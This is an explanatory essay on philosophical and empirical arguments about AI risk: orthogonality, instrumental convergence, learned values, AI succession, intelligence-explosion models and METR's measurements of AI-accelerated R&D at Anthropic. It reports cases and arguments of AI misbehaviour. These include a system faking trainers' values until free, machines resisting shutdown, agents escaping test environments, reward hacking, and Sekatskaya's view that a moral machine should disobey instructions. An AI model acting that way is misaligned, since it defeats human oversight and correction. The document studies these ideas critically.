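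The slow spread of AI through offices and hospitals would give little protection against a machine that broke into computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves pointed out in May 2026 that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They base their case for safety on defence instead. Programs that find software flaws far faster than unaided people have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to repair their systems.

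Repair, however, depends on the same slow institutions. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026), maintainers had fixed 217 of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of AI discoveries, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to them. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of all recorded flaws, according to the French technology site Clubic (November 2026). But the number recorded in 2026 was already more than double the 2025 total by mid-November, so a steady share means the number attackers exploit has roughly doubled too.

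## The view that being surpassed need not be a disaster

Some people accept that machines will surpass us, and even that we may lose control of them, but deny that this must end badly. Some expect a more intelligent mind to be more moral. Others point out that machines never evolved a wish to dominate, and still others expect machines to absorb human values from human writing. A few think that machines would be worthy successors and that people should be glad to let them take our place.

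### Whether intelligence brings better morals

Immanuel Kant held that morality comes from reason, so a being that reasoned better would see more clearly what is right and be more willing to do it. On this view, machines would rapidly become more virtuous as their intelligence rapidly grew. Hume's followers disagree, and Bostrom designed his defence of the orthogonality thesis to work whether Kant or Hume was right.

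Müller and Cannon (2021) raised a newer objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduced the case for alarm to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, of the human kind or greater, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. The argument would then fail in the same way as the argument that feathers cannot be dark because they are light.

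Müller and Cannon tried giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks false to them, because people do revise their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of a life. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Chess programs have beaten every human for years, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous one would have to take account of facts outside the game, for example that it could not win if somebody switched it off. In their view, the ability to consider such facts is part of general intelligence.

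Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but it never considers that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence suggests how a planner can consider the whole world while judging everything in it by a single goal. Thinking about the power switch or the bank helps a Go program win, but giving up Go doesn't, so the program has no reason to do it.

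Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, worked this reply out in detail. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why such an intelligent machine could not look beyond its narrow view and notice the worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that could do this would have had a different goal all along, to make paperclips until something worthier came up.

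He allowed for unusual cases. A stronger machine might promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the first machine adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it found if the first machine refused. The first machine would compare the totals and change its goal.

Häggström admitted that his reply to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what the two sides dispute. He then wrote that moral convergence would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

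Few specialists seem to hold the whole combination. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality. About 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive or reason to do it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

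Dung argues that even internalism would not protect anyone. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that the professor's moral judgments are sincere. They would say the same of a machine that called killing wrong while turning people into paperclips, which Dung describes as "not comforting."

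A more promising version of the argument is about how minds learn. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely linked to learning to respond to its other features, and cited the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If Railton is right, machines would normally acquire moral abilities as they became highly intelligent, and engineers could not easily remove those abilities without damaging the rest. Dung replies that a machine could recognise what is right without wanting to do it. He adds that engineers can already train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to move in circles forever because that collects points. But he leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce broad, real-world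 competence. If it could not, the orthogonality thesis would matter less in practice.

Machines might also arrive at human-like norms because those norms work. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares this to the way sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that people from different cultures can reach similar moral conclusions when they share evidence and ways of reasoning, and suggests that an AI capable of reflection could join them. But Sekatskaya's mechanism works only while cooperation benefits both sides. It would be weakest when machines no longer needed people, which is when people would depend on it most. A rule against killing members of one's own group also might not protect people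 if machines saw them as outsiders, just as the human version does little to protect cows.

A machine that found the moral truth would not necessarily side with us. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2015) warns that superintelligences designed to be friendly may conclude that humans do not matter and reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose. Sekatskaya thinks a truly moral machine would have a duty to disobey any instruction that conflicted with objective morality, and expects it to object to being treated as a mere tool.

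Moral convergence therefore reduces the danger without removing it. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, found the criticisms of orthogonality "far from conclusive", though he also called the theory tentative. In 2021 he recommended treating the matter as one of probability. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe without moral convergence at 10 per cent, and the chance that convergence will occur and protect us completely at 20 per cent, the overall risk is 8 per cent. The complaint in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* that writers move from saying hostile AI is possible to treating it as likely applies to the 10 per cent estimate.

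Many people expect intelligent machines to be good. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In two of them, participants rated an AI similar to current models, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read that it had become more intelligent then rated it as more moral, but also as more dangerous. The association has some basis, since today's more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. But Myers and Everett attribute this largely to companies' safety training, and note that models without such training do not show the same agreement.

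### Machines without evolved drives

Another reassuring argument assumes that goals and intelligence are separate. In a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that stories of AI takeover project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued that people mistakenly associate intelligence with dominance because of how humans evolved. Our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank and have offspring. But Zador and LeCun held that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without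 a clear hierarchy. Orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone contributes more to the wish to dominate than intelligence does. They also argued that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, because natural selection never acted on them.

Bostrom agrees with nearly all of this. He wrote that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury, reputation or offspring, and that engineers could build one that placed no value on its own survival. Zador and LeCun infer from this separation of goals and intelligence that a machine will serve whatever goals we give it, whereas Bostrom infers that a machine could have reasons to protect itself that have the same effect as a survival instinct.

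His example is the tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one in, but most people do, because not filing would cause trouble that interfered with other things they want. Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent for coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". A chess program defends its king without fearing death. The argument doesn't rely on instincts, so evidence about elephants and hormones doesn't weaken it. It would fail if machines didn't pursue goals consistently enough to reason in this way, or if the reasoning led them to seek only a little power.

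In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) takes up the first of these possibilities, arguing that we use the word "goal" for two different things. An animal's goals are drives that it carries into every situation, tied to a sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive, whereas an AI system's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. A language model does nothing unless someone asks it for something. Many products also briefly combine several specialised models and then disband them, leaving no lasting entity that could scheme.

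Boudry extends the point to deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes become more common if the trick works. A language model in use faces no comparable selection, since its future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He thinks such models show only the appearance of deception, much as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of romance. He also considers today's AI fully domesticated, even though engineers may not understand how it works inside. Breeders produced gentle dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

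Boudry's account fits a chatbot better than an agent that a company leaves to run a project for weeks. One reader replied that the time agents can spend pursuing a goal has been doubling about every seven months, and that customers will pay for agents that persist. A false message can also do harm even if its sender has nothing to gain. A bank customer who trusts a fraudulent email loses the same money whether a person or an AI wrote it. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying, and that natural selection could in time make machines selfish if they copied themselves freely. He would therefore ban the release of self-replicating agents, and he expects people to need tame AIs to hunt down feral ones.

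Supporters of the evolutionary argument less often mention that natural selection gave people sympathy, loyalty and love of their children, as well as rivalry. A machine that has no urge to dominate because it did not evolve would lack those kinder feelings too. Unless its training made it kinder, it would be the indifferent machine that Yudkowsky described.

### Values learned from human writing

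Training might teach AI systems to act morally. Language models learn from an enormous record of how people praise, blame, apologise and care for one another, and companies then train them further to behave well. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that such models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

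Thorstad tested this on an example from Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, a model he described as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with this single aim. It listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused, explaining that the purpose was to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad concludes that the danger of machines taking goals too literally applies mainly to systems given their goals as simple formulas.

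Thorstad is also unconvinced by examples of misgeneralisation such as the CoinRun agent. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge would make so crude an error. He thinks some misalignment is likely, but a machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned without being a threat. He wants those who predict catastrophe to show that the errors will be far larger than that.

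Grace asks how large an error in an AI's values people could tolerate, given that their own values might still differ however long they reflected. One person might even reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future decided by an AI whose values fell within this human range would be no worse, on average, than one decided by some other person. Incentives are enough to keep behaviour acceptable across a wider range of values. Most wicked people do nothing terrible on most days because they would not gain from it. Grace expects this wider range to shrink as an agent becomes more capable, since a powerful agent has less to fear from others.

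Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. If a designer left boredom out of a machine's goals, for instance, the machine might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated for ever. In her best-known illustration, Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But a program that learns from photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might make that mistake, and listing human values from memory is rather similar. Grace also found it hard to describe values that were very close to human ones but still disastrous.

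The comparison is a good answer to the fear that something will be left off a list, but it works less well for a system that searches for extremes. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and two colleagues used a search program to find pictures that an image-recognition network would label with great confidence. Many of the results looked to people like static or abstract patterns, yet the network was over 99 per cent sure that each showed a particular object or animal. The network had learned to recognise ordinary photographs very well, but the search had produced pictures very unlike them. A powerful machine that pushed a learned idea of human welfare to its maximum might similarly produce situations very unlike those it had learned from, though one that merely did its work with ordinary human decency in mind would have no reason to do so.

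People also can't check a motive by looking at it, as they can a face. Grace herself makes an exception for a system that understands its situation. Such a system might pretend to have the values its trainers wanted until it was free to act on other values, which "could be just about anything".

GPT-4o's refusal shows that it can give the answer a decent person would give about giving everyone tumours. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do if it could run the trials, because, as with Dung's ethics professor, a system can recognise the right answer without being moved by it. How agents behave when finishing a task would require breaking a rule is better evidence than their answers about imaginary cases. Still, the refusal is some evidence against the fear of early writers on AI risk that a machine would not understand what people meant, though the main worry now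 is that it would not care.

Suppose training did produce a machine that cared about people. Sekatskaya asks whether it would keep its conscience if it became able to rewrite itself. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. Those of us who care about babies would refuse it, even if we were offered a reward and were certain of avoiding punishment. We would judge the pill by the values we have now, just as Häggström's machine judges a change of goal by the number of paperclips. The same reluctance to change goals that makes a bad machine hard to reform would also help preserve a good machine's values.

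This works only if the machine cares about people for their own sake. Sekatskaya believes the machine won't if its makers impose their values on it under threat of retraining or deletion, because it will see those values as outside constraints and look for ways around them. She prefers a social contract between people and digital agents. Her view requires today's systems to have something like a stake in their own survival, which Boudry denies. Children don't choose the values their parents teach them either, and many grow up to hold those values sincerely.

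Hinton has largely given up on controlling AI, so he hopes to make it care about us. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would care about people even when it was smarter than they were, as Shein reported in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* (2025). "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He returned to the idea a year later, after several companies' AI agents had broken out of test environments. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, quotes him as doubting that we can keep control by "just outthinking them". Hinton wants machines to care about us more than they care about themselves, and thinks we may be able to arrange this while we are still in charge.

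A baby is fed and protected by a more intelligent adult, so a large gap in ability need not be fatal to the weaker side. But the adult's concern for the baby evolved over a long time, and nobody knows how to train an equivalent into a machine or confirm that it is there. Hinton himself presents the idea as a direction for research. Even a machine that cared about people could overrule them, as good parents overrule small children, and the machines in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" ruin human life by protecting it. Parents also expect their children to grow up and take over, whereas people looked after by a superintelligence might never become independent.

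### Machines as successors

Some thinkers see intelligent machines as humanity's children. Hans Moravec, whose work on the retina produced one of the estimates of the brain's computing power, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that people would benefit from the machines' labour for a while. Then the machines would set off on their own, and humanity would quietly fade away like an aged parent. Moravec did not see this as a tragedy, since the machines would carry on our culture, and some people might join them by having their minds copied into computers.

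Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has made the case more recently. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for the handover to AI and not to resist it. He explained why in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that no single authority governs humanity or could enforce a common policy, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to acquire resources and power over time. Sutton regards the shift from beings that reproduce to beings that are designed as a great stage in the history of the universe, and thinks we can choose to be proud of it.

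People who think power comes from money, law and armies would reject this argument's step from intelligence to power. And even if succession were certain to happen one day, that would not make it good or its timing unimportant, just as we punish murder even though everyone dies eventually.

People now alive have claims that a better replacement would not satisfy. A hospital may not kill a patient because somebody else would enjoy the bed more. A world of wise and happy machines might be better than ours from an impartial point of view, but the people who had died to make room for it would gain nothing. The strength of this objection depends on how the replacement happens. Müller and Cannon do not advocate human extinction, but they think there are some arguments for regarding it as the best outcome, and they note that it might not involve harming anyone. If people freely chose to have fewer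 children over many centuries, nobody would be killed. The objection would be stronger against a takeover within a few years. Even a gradual decline would raise the question of consent if a few companies decided what our successors were like.

Thorstad lists several grounds on which philosophers might deny that a future without people would be a catastrophe. One is that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous. Another is that adding happy beings who would otherwise never have existed does not make the world better. These two are hard to combine, because anyone who accepts the second has no reason to welcome trillions of happy machines that would otherwise never have existed.

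A committed utilitarian might welcome them anyway, and so might a machine. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that correctly concludes that pleasure is the only good. It would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so a machine with perfect morals would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people kept the Milky Way and hedonium filled the remaining hundred billion or so galaxies. The utilitarian would lose about one part in a hundred billion of the total, and people would keep everything they have ever seen with the naked eye, apart from a few neighbouring galaxies.

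Supporters of succession also need the successors to be worth having. Moravec's comparison with children assumes that the machines will inherit something from us, such as curiosity, art or affection. A machine that filled the galaxy with paperclips would have inherited none of these, despite being more intelligent than its makers. Developers who wanted worthy successors would therefore have to solve much of the same problem as those who wanted obedient machines, although they could accept a wider range of results.

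The heirs might also feel nothing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a technically brilliant civilisation with nobody to enjoy it, and called it a Disneyland without children. Philosophers cannot yet say whether a society of machines would be like this. Functionalists hold that mental states are defined by what they do, so a machine with the right organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of. As Sekatskaya explains, their opponents think that even a complete account of those functions would leave out experience, and others suspect that consciousness requires particular biological mechanisms. Nobody can observe from outside whether a machine has experiences, and she does not expect broad agreement soon.

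Someone who simply multiplies probabilities by amounts of happiness might accept the gamble. If a machine civilisation could hold a million times as much happiness as ours, even a one in a thousand chance that it was conscious would make it worth a thousand human civilisations. But the same person should be willing to wait. Energy and matter will be available for billions of years, so we would lose very little by spending a few centuries finding out whether machines can feel, while handing everything to machines that turned out to feel nothing could be impossible to undo.

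## Whether machines that design machines would pull away from people

People could spend centuries on such questions only if machines did not get too far ahead of them in that time. Those who expect slow progress think machines' lead over people would stay modest or grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Others expect machines to take over the work of improving machines, so that each gain speeds up the next.

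### Good's loop and Chalmers's version

Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Since people had designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. That machine would be a better designer still, and the process would repeat. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take.

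In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will exist within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. He allowed that a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop the process at any stage.

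Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The second premise requires a method of making minds that engineers can keep improving. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but getting better at it does not produce cleverer children. Machine learning meets the requirement because engineers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

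The argument depends mostly on its third premise. That premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the machine that started the series. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent.

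Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require a single scale of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt exists. It requires only an ability, such as programming, that machines can use to build machines with more of it, and other abilities that rise along with it. Scientific skill might rise with programming skill while wisdom does not, so an intelligence explosion could make machines much better at some things and leave them mediocre at others.

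In a speed explosion, machines become faster without becoming cleverer. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that machines of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Conversely, each machine could be cleverer than the last while all of them ran at the same speed. The speed explosion is the easier of the two to doubt, because a chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think.

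### A toy model

A simple equation helps show what the two sides disagree about. Let I be the intelligence of the best machines, as a multiple of its starting value, and let it grow at the rate dI/dt = I^r. One unit of time is how long the machines would take to double their intelligence if they kept gaining it at their starting rate.

| Time | r = 0.5: I = (1 + t/2)^2 | r = 1: I = e^t | r = 1.5: I = (1 − t/2)^−2 |
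|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no finite value |

The exponent r reflects the balance between two opposing effects. Each time intelligence doubles, the machines do research faster, but the next doubling takes more research because the easier improvements have already been made. If the two effects balance, r is 1 and every doubling takes the same time, 0.69 units. If difficulty grows faster than research speed, r is below 1 and the doublings slow down. At r = 0.5, each takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. If research speed grows faster than difficulty, r is above 1 and the doublings speed up. At r = 1.5, each takes only 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two units of time. In the speed explosion, where each doubling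 takes half as long as the one before, r is 2.

The equation's solution becomes infinite at t = 2 because it applies the same rule at every level of intelligence and sets no limit on chips, energy or experiments. Real machines would meet some limit first. In practice, the divergence means that the loop would not slow down until it reached that limit.

Small differences in r have large effects, but only after a while. At t = 1, machines with r = 0.9 have reached 2.6 times their starting intelligence, and those with r = 1.1 have reached 2.9 times. At t = 9, the figures are about 600 and 10 billion. Someone who measured progress only in the early stages would find it very hard to tell the two apart. Even at r = 0.5, machines reach 36 times their starting level by t = 10, so a value below 1 doesn't keep their lead small forever, though it does give people more time between one doubling and the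 next.

### Whether improvements run out

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that philosophers who predict an intelligence explosion support their assumptions about growth too weakly. He expects good ideas to become harder to find because researchers use up the easy ones first. He also expects physical limits on chips, energy and materials, as well as bottlenecks, since a process with several necessary parts goes no faster than its slowest part.

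The first of these objections has the most data behind it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. In their best-known case, computer chips, keeping density doubling every two years or so took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s, with the number of researchers estimated from company spending. Density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before.

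This figure can also support the other side. In those decades, better chips did little to produce better chip designers, so companies had to hire more people. If each doubling had increased the amount of research by more than 15 per cent, the doublings would have sped up, and r would have been above 1. To settle the matter, the finding that ideas get harder to find has to be compared with how much research the new machines can do.

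The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a more general case for diminishing returns in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). A system could improve itself infinitely many times and never exceed twice its original intelligence, if it first improves by half and each later improvement is half the size of the last. Walsh also cited what Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called the complexity brake, the idea that the problems might grow harder more quickly than the machines improved.

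In a reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which eventually passes any number. This does little to help the argument, because the series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. If each generation of machines took only a month to build, that would take about a thousand years. His earlier paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), listed reasons for doubt, including that some tasks have a best possible solution. For example, a program that already plays perfect checkers can't play better by becoming more intelligent.

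He also suggested that physical limits may be too far away to matter. The energy figures for current chips partly support this. Chips could double in efficiency between 14 and 28 more times before reaching the minimum energy use that physics allows, depending on how many bits an operation has to erase. The last of those doublings might be too expensive, but even ten would multiply the computing done per unit of energy by about a thousand.

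Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepted that Good's word "unquestionably" was too strong. He tried to turn the dispute into a question about returns on investment, or how much more mental work a machine can do after putting mental work into improving itself. He illustrated the possible results with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. The output grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

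Yudkowsky described three scenarios. In the fizzle, each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more effort, and a million copies of von Neumann achieve only a little more than one did. In the combustion, AI joins the world economy as one more source of research, and growth speeds up gradually. He attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted an economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. The change would badly disrupt people's lives but leave them some chance to react. In the explosion, a single system improves its own software and buys or steals more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a factory.

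Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion and answered the argument from diminishing returns by saying that human history is a poor guide. People invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas a machine could make equivalent improvements to itself. He added that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence cannot have become drastically harder to improve along the way. In a footnote he called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It is some evidence that intelligence did not become harder to improve as it approached the human level, but it doesn't show how hard further improvement would be.

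The more recent debate is about what AI researchers need besides intelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the best evidence against acceleration. Better algorithms may help only when training uses more computing power, and more researchers may need more computing power for experiments. Machines may quickly make the improvements that are easy for them and then slow down. Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may be progress in data, and some gains from data, such as filtering out bad text before training, may be available only once. Even without these obstacles, AI companies could run out of money, or governments could stop them.

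### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Until recently the debate had little direct evidence. The best so far comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

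METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

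The main measurement uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up.

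Such estimates also depend on when the analyst thinks the change began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's own calculation from earlier in 2026 gave a speed-up of 1.86 if the break came with its model Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it came with the next, Opus 4.6. METR had access to newer models that Anthropic had not released, and these made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a single jump.

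METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, though hiring and other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more.

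The staff reported much larger effects, saying in informal polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In a METR trial in early 2025, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they were 19 per cent slower. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is only of historical interest, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

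Working faster is also different from achieving more. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. One reason for the difference, which METR researcher Thomas Kwa has examined, is that work other than coding can hold research back however fast the coding gets. If a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half on work that AI cannot speed up, instant coding would at most double their output.

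Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose only that the evidence existed and that its conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings but defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its judgment easier to trust, although METR depends on companies for future access.

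### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that the company's Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the estimate uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" work if it can complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

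Anthropic had its own models produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own, or miss decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down. The rise from under 1 per cent is so large that even considerable errors in the ratings would not account for all of it, provided Anthropic used the same method in both months.

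But the share of the work that Claude led does not measure how much it sped up progress. If that 26 per cent had taken no time, and everything else had gone at its old pace, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead. Some of what Claude led may also have been minor work that nobody would otherwise have done.

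Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the policy's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment by her colleagues at METR, Ajeya Cotra said that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

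On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy allows for this if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic relied on expectation, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore mainly a forecast by people with unusually good information. Because the company was about to sell shares to the public, they also had reasons both to be careful and to boast.

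### From a doubled pace to a value of r

The doubling doesn't prove that r is above 1, though the rising rate METR found is consistent with it, since the percentage growth rate in the toy model rises only if r exceeds 1. The size of r depends on how much more intelligent the models became in the meantime, which the index can't measure because nobody knows how much intelligence a point represents. Suppose each point stands for the same percentage gain in intelligence and the loop caused the whole speed-up. Then r would be 1.5 if intelligence rose fourfold while the pace doubled, but about 1.15 if intelligence rose a hundredfold.

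The feedback loop from better models to faster research may also have contributed less to the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress across the industry had already accelerated by about 90 per cent in April 2024, when AI was doing far less of the research. That speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace once without any such feedback. AI assistance could work the same way, raising the pace once and then leaving it steady. To tell a loop from a single step, observers would need to see the pace rise repeatedly as the models improved.

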